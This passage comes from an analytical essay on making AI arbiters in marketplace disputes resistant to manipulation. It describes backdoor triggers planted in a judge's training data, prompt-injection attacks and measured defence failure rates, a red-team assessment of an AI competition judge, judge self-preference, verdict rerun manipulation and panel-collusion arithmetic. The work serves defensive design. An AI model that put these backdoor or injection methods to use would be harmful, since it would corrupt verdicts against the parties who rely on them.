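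In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The prosecutors have charged the director, the deputy and two owners of technology companies, but as of mid-August 2026 they had not indicted any of them.

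Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) adds that the case covers 19 procurements with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. A special court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and prosecutors do not allege that anyone tampered with the system. According to Tirana Times, the website Pravda repeatedly published false information about Diella, mainly from pro-Kremlin Telegram users, weeks before prosecutors announced the real investigation.

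The allegations still matter for judging Rama's promise because prosecutors say the officials rigged the tenders by choosing the winners in advance and inflating the value of the contracts. An official can do both before any bid arrives, and three of Diella's four planned tasks belong to that stage. If the rules for bidders demand a certificate that only one company holds, a model that no bidder can persuade will correctly award that company the contract, so a perfectly honest P will carry out the corruption in C.

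Having the model draft the rules only moves the problem, since somebody has to write the model's instructions. Jakes notes the worry that whoever programs such a system could make it ignore certain evidence of corruption. Anliker mentions the risk that politicians could blame the AI for their own decisions.

### Hidden triggers in a judge's training data

Someone who can't choose the model or write its instructions may still be able to influence its training and plant a backdoor, which is a rule that the model learns in training and follows only when a particular trigger appears. The trigger might be a rare word. If submissions containing that word have high marks in the training data whatever their quality, the grader will learn to give high marks whenever the word appears.

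*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls both the judge's training data and one of the models it scores. Inserting a single-token trigger into 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score. The attacker's legitimate average must therefore have been at most a third of the maximum, so the backdoor rewarded work that the judge would otherwise have marked as poor. The paper was published at a conference in early 2025, so its judges are models from 2024 or earlier, and the effect on current ones could be larger or smaller.

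Tong and colleagues distinguish three ways an attacker can get access. The attacker can put text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it, work labelling the training examples, or alter the model's parameters directly. The last is easiest for the model's supplier.

In the marketplace, the large seller could supply more than 1% of the training signal without breaking into any system. If the arbiter learns from both sides' ratings of all 10,000 decisions, the seller's 1,000 ratings are 5% of the total. The seller's name appears in all its cases and could become a trigger if the seller rates all its wins highly and all its losses badly. Ratings from the 1,000 buyers on the other side would work against this, but people with a single dispute have less reason to submit ratings. The marketplace can reduce this risk by replacing parties' names with neutral labels before training and judging,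 and by giving the two sides of each case equal weight.

An attacker who knows the trigger for a judge's backdoor succeeds nearly every time. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor, because the judge behaves normally on any file without the trigger. If the trigger is one token out of 100,000, a tester who adds a different random token to each of 1,000 files has about a 1% chance of hitting it.

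Tong and colleagues argue against filtering out suspicious submissions, because wrongly blocking honest ones would be unfair to the people who wrote them. Their defence is to train two judges separately, one to score single answers and one to compare pairs, then merge their parameters into one model. They report that merging eliminated the backdoor and kept the judge as good as the best available at both tasks. But an attacker who expected this could try to poison both judges. Merging also doesn't protect the parties from a supplier who wants the backdoor there, because only whoever trains the judge can do it.

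### Judges and their makers' other models

A judge may also favour text from its own maker's models. Research from 2024 found that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it, possibly because they assign a higher probability to text that resembles what they would have written. This could affect an arbiter when the parties use AI, for example if a buyer drafts a statement with one company's chatbot and the seller uses another's. On a platform where AI agents hire one another, the evaluator and the provider might run on the same model.

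The best current evidence comes from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote 15 research papers. GPT-6 Astra checked every paper for integrity, including whether its reported numbers matched the agent's own files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues reanalysed the results in *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

| Maker of the agents | Papers | Passed GPT-6 Astra's integrity check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 17 |
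| Anthropic | 60 | 4 |
| Makers of open-weight models | 45 | 0 |

An OpenAI agent listed as astra-6, apparently the same model as the judge, GPT-6 Astra, did best, passing 11 times out of 15. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's agents, or those agents may simply have kept better records. To check, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric. Claude ranked the makers in the same order, so the OpenAI agents' lead is probably not due only to having an OpenAI judge.

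But Opus 5.5 passed twice as many papers. Each paper had about 18 criteria and failed if it missed any one of them, so a judge that is slightly stricter on each criterion passes far fewer papers. If the criteria were independent, a judge that passes 94% of them would pass about 33% of papers, and one that passes 98% would pass about 70%.

A comparison between judges therefore has to subtract their general leniency before it can measure favouritism. Let A(a) be the average score that maker A's judge gives to text from maker A's models, A(b) the score it gives to text from maker B's models, and so on. The quantity

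[A(a) − B(a)] − [A(b) − B(b)]

is zero if neither judge favours its own side, however lenient either one is. If judge A gives averages of 7.0 and 6.0, and judge B gives 7.5 and 7.1, it comes to −0.5 − (−1.1), or 0.6 points. That is the sum of the two judges' self-preferences. To separate them, the tester needs a neutral third judge or human marks. The calculation also assumes that a lenient judge is equally lenient to everybody.

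Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that 30 papers are too few to isolate such an effect, and Opus 5.5 also ran in different software with different access to the files. How strongly current judges favour their makers' models is therefore unknown.

For some questions, a program can replace the judge and remove the problem. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces each number in a paper back to the result file it came from. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers it examined. Given the same evidence, Opus 5.5 confirmed more of the genuine numbers than the program did, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers that belonged to a different experiment.

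### Naming and freezing the model

Wolters Kluwer suggests adapting the safeguards that arbitration bodies developed for human arbitrators. An institution would keep a list of approved models, the record of each case would name the model and version used, and a party could object to a model with a known bias.

The model's version matters as much as its name. A contract that specified only Claude would have covered both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but consumers' share of wins fell from 14% under the first to 5% under the second. The supplier decides when to release a new version, so the balance of a contract could shift without either party doing anything.

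The marketplace could freeze the version instead, but a frozen model keeps its weaknesses, and fixing one quickly may require a new version. Attackers also have longer to practice their attacks on a model that never changes. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the marketplace may have to replace it.

A sensible compromise would fix the version for each dispute on the day a party files it and apply changes only to later disputes. Before each change, an independent body would run the old and new versions on the same set of past cases and publish how many verdicts changed in each direction. For the two Claude versions, it would have published the figures of ten and one. The marketplace could still switch versions, but it would have to defend a change that moved 9% of cases toward sellers. The body should keep the test cases secret, because a supplier who knew them could train a model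 to do well on them.

Publishing overall win rates is cheaper and would give a buyer with one dispute some of the information the large seller already has. But a win rate is hard to interpret by itself. A 3% win rate for consumers could be correct if nearly all their complaints are baseless. Running two models on identical files avoids this problem because the merits are the same for both.

Freezing and disclosure also don't prevent a biased initial choice. A marketplace could pick the most seller-friendly of 20 set-ups, disclose its choice in full and never change it. The approved list is supposed to prevent this, but interested parties could then try to influence whoever keeps the list, and the fees for being on it may come from the companies that write the contracts.

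### Conflicts of interest and published instructions

A human arbitrator has to disclose ties to the parties. For a model, the equivalent disclosure would cover the ties of its supplier, its operator and anyone who trained or configured it. Disqualifying every supplier with a commercial tie to either side would probably leave few models to choose from, since the main suppliers sell to very many companies. It seems more workable to bar a supplier from cases in which it or its AI agent is a party, and to stop either side from choosing the model alone. The marketplace should also disclose which side pays its fees.

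The instructions need to be as open as the model. In Lemon's disputes, much depended on how far the customer had to prove the claim, and two versions of one model applied different standards. If the marketplace stated in its rules who must prove that the coffee machine arrived broken, and how certain the arbiter has to be, changing the model would probably change fewer verdicts. Buyers could also read the rule before buying, and consumer groups could argue against it.

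Publishing the full prompt also helps attackers, as happened in the Freysa game. The parties mainly need to know the criteria, so the marketplace can publish those and leave out the parts about detecting manipulation. To show that it hasn't edited the unpublished parts, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the whole prompt, a short string computed from the text. Changing even one letter changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different text that gives the same one. An auditor who later receives the prompt can check that it matches the published hash.

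### Proof of which model ran

A buyer can't tell from a verdict whether the marketplace used the model named in the contract. A cheaper model, or the same model with an extra line in its instructions, would return text that looks much the same. The two technical ways to prove what ran both start with the supplier publishing a hash of the model's parameters.

One method relies on processors that can run a program in a sealed area of memory, compute a hash of what they have loaded, and sign the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. This adds fairly little to the cost of a verdict, but the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody with physical access to the machine has extracted the key.

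The other relies on a mathematical proof that the verdict came from running the model with the published hash on the submissions and criteria. The operator produces this proof without revealing the model's parameters, and the buyer no longer has to trust a chip. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the verdict, which is a serious obstacle for large models and particularly for disputes worth $200.

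Either kind of proof would show that the marketplace used the agreed model, but not that the model is fair. The proof would still be valid if the marketplace had chosen the model because it favours sellers, or if the model had a backdoor.

The proof has to cover the parties' submissions as well as the model. Otherwise, the marketplace could drop the buyer's photographs from the file and still prove that it ran the right model on what was left. Each party should therefore be able to check that the proof includes a hash of everything they sent.

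Reruns are another gap, because a model's verdict can depend partly on random numbers. Suppose the arbiter finds for the buyer 60% of the time in a particular case. A marketplace that wants the seller to win can run it up to five times and submit the first run that goes the seller's way. Its chance of getting one is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

and the proof for that run is perfectly genuine. To prevent this, the rules have to allow a single run and fix the random numbers beforehand, from a source that the marketplace doesn't control.

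Once those gaps are closed, proof of execution makes independent testing much more useful. Buyers can learn about their own cases from a comparison like the one on Lemon's disputes only if the marketplace runs the model that the testers examined. Without proof, the marketplace could submit one model for testing and use another to decide real disputes.

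## Keeping the parties' words apart from the verdict

A proof that the agreed model ran on the complete file is valid even if a sentence hidden in that file decided the case. To prevent hidden text from deciding cases, the marketplace has to control how the parties' words reach the model that decides. The easiest way is to add a few lines to the prompt, and the most thorough is to stop that model from reading the submissions at all.

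### Warnings, markers and filters

Operators can warn the grader to ignore any instructions in the submission. They can also mark off the submission with tags and note that everything between them is data. Some also repeat the grader's own instructions after the submission, so that the grader reads them last.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested these measures and several others on graders of machine translations. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score by more than any real change in quality would explain. In the table, "honest work preserved" means the share of honest submissions that a filter lets through or, for the other defences, how closely the grader keeps to its normal scores.

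| Defence | Attacks that still succeed (%) | Honest work preserved (%) | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | None |
| Warning | 62 | 93 | None |
| Markers | 61 | 93 | None |
| Instructions repeated at the end | 64 | 92 | None |
| Filter for improbable wording | 28 | 43 | Two scoring passes |
| Language model asked to spot attacks | 27 | 67 | One extra call |
| Splitting words into unusual pieces | 17 | 30 | Almost none |

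The first three defences made no clear difference, since the small rises are within the variation between languages. The others stopped many attacks but did a lot of damage to honest work. Li and colleagues rank the defences by averaging the share of attacks that succeed with the share of honest work lost, so lower scores are better. The attack-spotting model ranks first with 30.3, but having no defence scores 29.9, so none of the defences improves on doing nothing on this measure.

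The rest of the prompt can matter more than a warning. One attack fooled a small Mistral model 38% of the time when the model was given a plain judging prompt and 96% of the time when it was given a popular, more detailed one. A marketplace should therefore repeat its security tests whenever it rewords the arbiter's instructions.

The attackers in that study did not adapt to the defences. Nasr and colleagues gave a search program up to 800 tries against AI assistants that read untrusted text while doing a task. The table shows part of their results.

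| Defence | Tasks completed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Fixed attack on Gemini (%) | Adaptive attack on Gemini (%) | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Markers | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Instructions repeated at the end | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
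| MELON (second run with another task) | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

Markers are free and seem to have helped GPT-5 mini. They did almost nothing for Gemini, against which the median successful search took 14 tries with markers and 13 without. PIGuard was the hardest defence to beat, but it nearly halved the number of tasks that Gemini completed. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 mini, with or without a defence.

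Adaptive attacks still succeeded more often than fixed ones in June 2026. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of defences on a small Qwen model. On average, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive one 41.8%.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) attacked a chatbot with three secrets in its prompt, testing each defence until it broke. The attacker sent ten messages a round. An input filter broke in round 39, a warning in round 49, markers in round 84 and repeated security rules in round 277. Each figure seems to come from a single campaign, so the order could easily change in another. When they combined the defences, the worst leak in 500 rounds was minor, which suggests that several weak defences together can hold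 out longer than any of them alone.

A program that blocked any reply containing text from the prompt did not leak in 15,000 attacks. Deep and several co-authors work for a company that sells security tools. The result is weaker than it sounds because their test counted a leak only if the reply contained the secret or other prompt text as written, which is nearly what the filter blocks. A reply with the secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter without counting as a leak. An arbiter can't use this kind of filter anyway, because a corrupt order to pay the seller contains the same words as an honest one.

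Filters on the submissions can also flag more clean files than malicious ones when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of the 20,000 files in the marketplace's 10,000 disputes contain an injection. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 180 files with injections and 396 without. If the marketplace automatically ruled against every flagged party, about two in three of the parties it punished would be innocent.

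Hidden text is easier to screen for. A program can turn each page into an image, read the image with character-recognition software, and report any text that is in the file but not in the image. This should catch white text on a white page with few false alarms. It can't catch visible instructions, or visible text that persuades without giving instructions.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by where they come from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes that a model follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI ranks the system message highest, then the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally the output of tools such as web searches.

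Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule in terms of sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies and Cᵢ the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i. Going down the ranks,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if this leaves at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

Guo and colleagues taught GPT-5 mini this rule with simple tasks that a program can check, such as including a certain word in every reply. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages designed to make GPT-5 mini fail, and revised them after seeing its replies. When people attacked the trained model, adapting their attacks as they went, it kept to the higher-ranked instructions 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, but its win rate against an older model in ordinary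 chat fell from 71% to 66%.

The training removed about two-thirds of the failures. But if each attempt has an independent 11.8% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten times will still succeed at least once about 70% of the time. It probably matters that the attacker adapts during training. Nasr and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign, a model trained on attacks prepared in advance, and raised the success rate of attacks against it from 2% to 96%.

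The rule suits assistants better than arbiters, because it gives even the lowest rank some authority. A model following it should obey an instruction in a tool's output if nothing ranked higher conflicts with it. This may be why most leading models obeyed the harmless instruction that ICML hid in its papers. In the coffee-machine case, a seller could write that an unclear photograph should count as showing no damage. If the marketplace's rules don't mention unclear photographs, the arbiter can obey the seller without breaking any of them. The marketplace can prevent this by stating in the system message that nothing in a submission is an instruction. Any order from a party then conflicts with the system message, which ranks higher.

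The software also has to label each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to anything with a privileged label, and describes attacks that forge such labels. The marketplace should therefore give submissions the lowest rank and remove anything in them that resembles a label. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no earlier published training method goes beyond three or four ranks. More ranks would not settle a dispute between a buyer and a seller, though, because both have the same rank.

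### One model reads, another decides

With all these defences, the deciding model still reads the parties' words. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a two-model alternative that Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model uses the tools without ever seeing that text. If the privileged model needs an e-mail address from a message, the quarantined model stores the address under a label, and the privileged model uses the label without reading the address.

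This strict version doesn't work for an arbiter, whose verdict has to depend on what the parties submitted. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass on numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can contain an instruction. For example, their shopping agent receives two scores for each product review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. They built three agents this way and report that no injection succeeded against any of them.

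In the coffee machine case, a program would first fill in the form with whatever the marketplace and the courier have on record. One run of the quarantined model would then read only the buyer's file, and another only the seller's. A program would reject any entry that is not a permitted value. The deciding model would receive only the completed form and the marketplace's rules.

| Field | Permitted values | Source | How a party could falsify it |
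|---|---|---|---|
| Days from delivery to complaint | Whole number | Marketplace's records | Tamper with the records |
| Damage noted on delivery | Yes, no, no record | Courier's records | Bribe or deceive the courier |
| Condition in the buyer's photographs | Damaged, undamaged, unclear | Model reading the buyer's file | Staged photograph or injection |
| Proof that the machine worked | Dated test report, statement only, none | Model reading the seller's file | Forged report or injection |

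The seller can no longer order the deciding model to pay. The seller also can't change the buyer's entries, because the run that fills them in never sees the seller's file. But an injection could still make the quarantined model enter "dated test report" when the seller has supplied only a statement. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this limit formally. An injection can't add an action to the system's plan, but it can corrupt the quarantined model's answer. In one of the paper's examples, that model copies private notes into a reply, which the system then sends.

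Jacob and colleagues don't try to stop false or misleading content. That limit is reasonable for a shopping agent, but false content is a large part of the problem for an arbiter. Still, the design means that an injection can achieve little more than an ordinary lie, and the marketplace can check for both in the same way. For instance, it could require the test report's number and have a program confirm it with the issuer.

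The form should record facts, not impressions. If one entry were a score from 0 to 10 for the strength of the seller's case, the quarantined model would in effect be deciding the dispute, and the seller's injection would only have to raise that score to succeed.

A short form also makes the deciding model easier to test. If each side's file produces three entries with three options each, there are 27 × 27 = 729 combinations for a given set of records. At 2 cents a call, the marketplace could check the verdict on every combination for about $15. It could even replace the deciding model with a table of those verdicts, which would amount to a fixed checklist, like the one for releasing escrow payments.

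But good arguments may not fit the form. Suppose the buyer notices that the serial number on the seller's test report belongs to a different machine. None of the fields covers this, so the best argument in the file never reaches the deciding model. If 5% of disputes depended on such arguments, and the arbiter got half of those disputes wrong, it would send $50,000 a year to the wrong side. The marketplace can add fields as it learns what is missing, but parties can falsify each new field too. A form would lose far more from essays, because much of their merit is in the writing.

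There is little evidence on how well these designs resist adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues did not test systems that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, because attacks on them would necessarily fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and are noticeably less useful. For an arbiter, a better test would measure how often an attacker can change an entry on the form.

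### A competition judge called Arbiter

Ordinary programming mistakes can also break the separation. Arbiter is an AI judge for competitions where teams give live demonstrations. One model watches and transcribes each demonstration, and a filter drops suspicious entries. Other models then score what is left, comment on it and answer questions. Arbiter Red Team's *Prompt Injection Security Assessment* (2026) lists nine weaknesses in this system, two of them critical.

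When the filter detected an injection, it dropped the entry before scoring, as intended. But the software then copied up to 200 characters of it into the prompts of two models the filter was supposed to protect, one that writes commentary and one that answers questions. It also told the commentary model to make fun of the attempt. The assessment recommends replacing the text with a short note that the filter caught something, and estimates that this would take two hours.

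The filter also made mistakes that hurt honest teams. It could treat an ordinary sentence about monitoring as an attack and drop it without telling anyone, and the team would lose credit. If the character-recognition program was missing, Arbiter stopped checking images for text and recorded this only once, at start-up.

The assessment rates the separation between Arbiter's models as strong, which seems generous. The scoring models apparently still receive descriptions and transcripts as free text, so their main protection is a filter with eleven patterns, and the assessment names encodings that get past all eleven. The assessment does not measure how often an attack changed a score.

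### Changing the answer and asking again

Operators can also check the judge by running it again with something changed. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) presents such a check for questions with known answers. The check targets "blind attacks", submissions written without knowing the right answer and meant to be judged correct whatever that answer is.

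The grader first compares the submission with the true answer, then with a false answer that the prompt presents as correct. An honest correct submission should pass the first time and fail the second. If a submission passes both times, the grader is ignoring the reference answer, and the system reports an attack.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 600 questions. For their attack, they submitted a reworded version of each question in place of an answer. Each figure in the table is out of 600.

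| Grader | Attacks accepted without the check | Attacks accepted with the check | Correct answers flagged as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 589 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 19 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 375 |

The check worked very well with the stronger models and badly with some weak ones. Llama accepted few attacks but also flagged most of the correct answers.

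However, the prompts probably exaggerate both the problem and how well the solution works. The normal prompt told the grader to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The second run's prompt told it to accept rephrased questions, which comes close to telling the grader which attack to look for. A fairer test would use a sensible marking prompt and attacks that the second prompt doesn't describe.

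It would also need an adaptive attacker. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, similarly runs the assistant again with a different task and looks for actions that appear both times. Their search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on a Llama model without any information about how the defence worked. An attacker with that information could write text that took effect only in the original run, and succeeded 95% of the time. An attacker might be able to write a submission that exploits the difference between a grader's two runs in the same way, especially if the false answer is absurd. A plausible false answer should make this harder.

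Only submissions that pass the first run need a second. At 2 cents a call, the second runs would cost the marketplace at most $200 for 10,000 disputes. A developer whose reward model scores a million answers could pay up to an extra $20,000.

A dispute has no reference answer, but the marketplace can test a verdict by changing a fact in the case. If the arbiter finds for the seller, the marketplace can rerun the case with the courier's record changed to show a crushed box instead of an intact one. If the seller still wins, the marketplace should use the result only as a reason to inspect the case more closely, not as proof of an attack, because the seller may have won on other grounds.

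### Deciding before seeing a score

An arbiter can also copy somebody else's conclusion from the file. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score between 0 and 1, an investigating model gathers evidence, and a judge model reads both and decides whether to flag the transaction. To see how much the judge depended on the score, Chaughule and colleagues changed it from 0.10 to 0.90 and left the evidence unchanged.

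The table shows the increase in the share of flagged cases, in percentage points. The written cases describe the facts in words, while the real transactions consist of anonymous measurements.

| Judge | Written cases, original prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Real transactions, original prompt | Real transactions, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
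| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The original prompt told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level, so in those columns the judge was partly following instructions. The neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate, and most of the models then relied on it much less. Qwen2.5 14B never flagged a real transaction under the neutral prompt, so its zero is not a sign of independence.

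Chaughule and colleagues then tried a design in which the judge decides without seeing any score. A separate rule checks the digital wallets involved, and a person reviews the case if the judge and the rule disagree. All eight illicit transactions in the test reached a person. Previously, they had done so in 35% of runs with Llama 8B and 45% with Qwen 14B. But the share of legitimate transactions that reached a person also rose, from 57% to 73% with Qwen and from 50% to 100% with Llama, which flagged every transaction once it had no score to copy.

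Hiding the score from the judge still left traces of it in the file, because the investigating model had seen the score and searched differently as a result. Given one high-score and one low-score case, a statistical model could tell which was which about 80% of the time from features such as the number of wallet lookups. If the marketplace wants an independent verdict, it has to keep sellers' star ratings and earlier reviewers' opinions from every model that helps prepare the file. To preserve any useful information in the score, it can record the arbiter's verdict first and then combine the two by a fixed rule.

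Quotations in the judge's reasons are weak evidence that it used the material it cites. When Chaughule and colleagues hid the score and swapped the relevant regulations for ones that did not apply, Llama 8B still flagged 90% of the written violations. In 50 of its 123 flags with the wrong regulations, it quoted one of those regulations word for word as the basis. The system's citation check accepted all 50 quotations because it tested only whether the words were in the source.

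The audit also found that the software silently cut off prompts that were too long. When Chaughule and colleagues set the limit so low that it cut off part of the judge's instructions, two models were each called 720 times and never returned a valid verdict. A buyer who wanted to stall an escrow until the refund deadline could try submitting an enormous file. The marketplace should therefore limit the length of each side's submission and reserve enough space for the instructions.

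## Panels, random selection, human review and appeal

Keeping the parties' words away from the deciding model makes it harder to sway, but some attacks will still succeed. An operator can therefore design the process so that swaying one arbiter is not enough to win.

### Panel arithmetic

A panel combines the separate verdicts of several arbiters, usually by majority. Suppose an attack has a chance p of swaying each judge, and the judges' failures are independent. The attack then wins over a panel of three with probability

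3p² − 2p³

If p is 10%, this comes to 2.8%. For a panel of five, the figure is 0.9%.

Independence is a lot to expect from language models, which have learned from much the same text. Suppose instead that half of the 10% comes from a weakness that all the judges share. In 5% of attacks, every judge gives way at once. In the other 95%, each judge gives way independently with probability r, which has to be about 5.3% to keep the total for each judge at 10%. The chance of swaying a panel of three is then

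0.05 + 0.95 × (3r² − 2r³) ≈ 5.8%

| Judges | Attack succeeds, independent failures (%) | Attack succeeds, half the risk shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 5.0 |

The failure rate in the last column cannot fall below 5%, however many judges the operator adds. Three judges that share only a quarter of their risk fail 4.1% of the time, which is better than seven that share half, so using more varied judges helps more than adding judges. Both are inexpensive, since three judges at 2 cents a verdict cost the marketplace $600 for its 10,000 coffee-machine disputes.

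The voting rule matters too. If the marketplace pays the seller only when all three judges agree, a seller with a bad case hardly ever succeeds. But a buyer with a bad case then has to sway only one judge, and succeeds 27% of the time if the judges' failures are independent. A developer who uses the lowest score from several reward models gets similar protection against bad answers. Unanimity works better there because no opposing party gains from a rejection, though the developer still loses some good answers.

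### How far attacks carry over

The most direct evidence on shared weaknesses comes from testing an attack developed on one model against another. In the October 2026 study of small open graders described earlier, such attacks worked on the second model 50.5% to 62.6% of the time. Suppose a party has an attack that always works on one member of a three-judge panel and works on each of the other two independently at those rates. The party would win at least one of the other two votes, and therefore a majority, 75% to 86% of the time.

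A party who practised on a model outside the panel would do a little worse, swaying a majority of a three-judge panel 51% to 68% of the time and a majority of a five-judge panel 51% to 73% of the time. Once an attack works on more than half of the available models, adding judges makes the attack more reliable. These figures are calculated from attacks on single small graders, and a panel of strong commercial models may resist such attacks much better.

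Style edits tuned to one grader carry over less well, so a mixed panel should protect better against polish than against injected orders.

How well a panel resists "master keys", the empty answers that graders accepted as correct, depends heavily on which models are on it. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-o1 accepted them 14.6%, 12.4% and 6.0% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of the three would accept about 3.2%. With the worst possible overlap, the majority would accept up to 16.5%, and the operator would do better to use GPT-o1 alone.

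A panel is nearly useless on some questions. In the test on sales calls, none of the seven models had the price list, and voting could not make up for that. Each model approved at least 27 of the 31 bad deals, so a majority would have approved at least 24 even if their mistakes had overlapped as little as possible.

Wolters Kluwer argues that a panel would average out the leanings of individual models, but it would do so only where those leanings differ. A panel of the three models in the Lemon experiment would have found for the consumer in 4 to 7 of the 99 cases, depending on how much ChatGPT's verdicts overlapped with Claude's. Claude Opus 4.7, the model closest to the human jurors, found for the consumer in 14 cases and would have been outvoted in most of them.

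### Drawing judges by lot

A party who knows which model will decide the case can concentrate on finding a trick that works on it. If the marketplace instead draws the arbiter at random from ten approved models, a trick that works on only one of them loses nine-tenths of its value. In the earlier example, the large seller's 30-point trick cost $20,000 to discover and was worth $60,000 over 1,000 disputes. With random selection, it would bring in only $6,000, less than it cost. If it worked on five of the ten models, it would bring in $30,000 and be profitable again.

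The bank contest suggests that a single trick can work on several models. A forged verification record worked at least once on 7 of 14 models. A panel of three drawn at random from those 14 has an even chance of including at least two of the seven.

The draw has to come after both sides have submitted their files, and a party must not be able to withdraw and file again in the hope of a better draw. The marketplace also shouldn't control the random numbers. It can publish the list of approved models in advance, keep the draw secret until the verdict, and then name the model and version in the record. The parties then get the disclosure they need, but an attacker doesn't learn in advance which model to prepare for. A determined attacker can still build a separate trick for each model on the list and put them all in one file, although that takes more work and makes the file easier for a filter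 to catch.

Wolters Kluwer compares large panels of models with the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens chosen by lot heard a case. But whoever maintains the list of approved models can bias every later draw without tampering with the random selection.

Random selection also makes luck more visible. Two buyers with identical evidence may get different verdicts because they drew different models, and a buyer who loses this way has a fair complaint. Drawing three models rather than one reduces the problem but does not remove it.

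### Planted cases and bonds

An operator, or an outside auditor, can mix disputes with known answers into the ordinary flow of cases. If a corrupted arbiter decides 5% of cases wrongly, the chance that at least one of n planted cases exposes it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which passes 95% at about 60 cases. The auditor can make them from old disputes with the names and details changed, so that neither the model nor the people running it can easily pick them out. At 2 cents a verdict the cases cost almost nothing to run, though somebody has to write them and settle the right answers.

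Planted cases reveal general faults, such as a cheaper model that the operator has secretly substituted. They will usually miss a fault that appears only in files from one party, such as a backdoor triggered by a seller's name. To find that kind of fault, the auditor has to plant cases that resemble that party's files.

A bond gives the person or company behind the arbiter something to lose. Suppose an evaluator on an AI-agent marketplace could sell a verdict for $200 and has a 10% chance of getting caught. By the formula for bribed officials given earlier, the bond has to be at least $1,800 to make honesty the better choice. An evaluator with 50 open disputes could sell all 50 verdicts while risking only that one bond, so it would have to grow to $90,000.

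Somebody also has to decide which verdicts were bad before anyone can forfeit a bond. In planted cases, the correct verdict is known in advance. For ordinary disputes, some blockchain courts use the jury's vote. Jurors put down a deposit, and those who vote with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose money.

### The P + epsilon attack

SchellingCoin, a proposed system for bringing outside facts onto a blockchain, would pay people who vote with the majority. This is supposed to produce honest votes because the truth is the easiest thing for strangers to agree on. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how to take over such a system at no cost, and credits the attack to Andrew Miller.

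Suppose jurors in a coffee-machine dispute earn P = $10 each if they vote with the majority and nothing otherwise. The buyer deserves to win. The seller promises that if the majority votes for the buyer, he will pay P + ε, here $11, to each juror who voted for him. If the majority votes for the seller, he pays no bribes.

| | Juror votes for buyer | Juror votes for seller |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for buyer, no promise | $10 | $0 |
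| Most others vote for seller, no promise | $0 | $10 |
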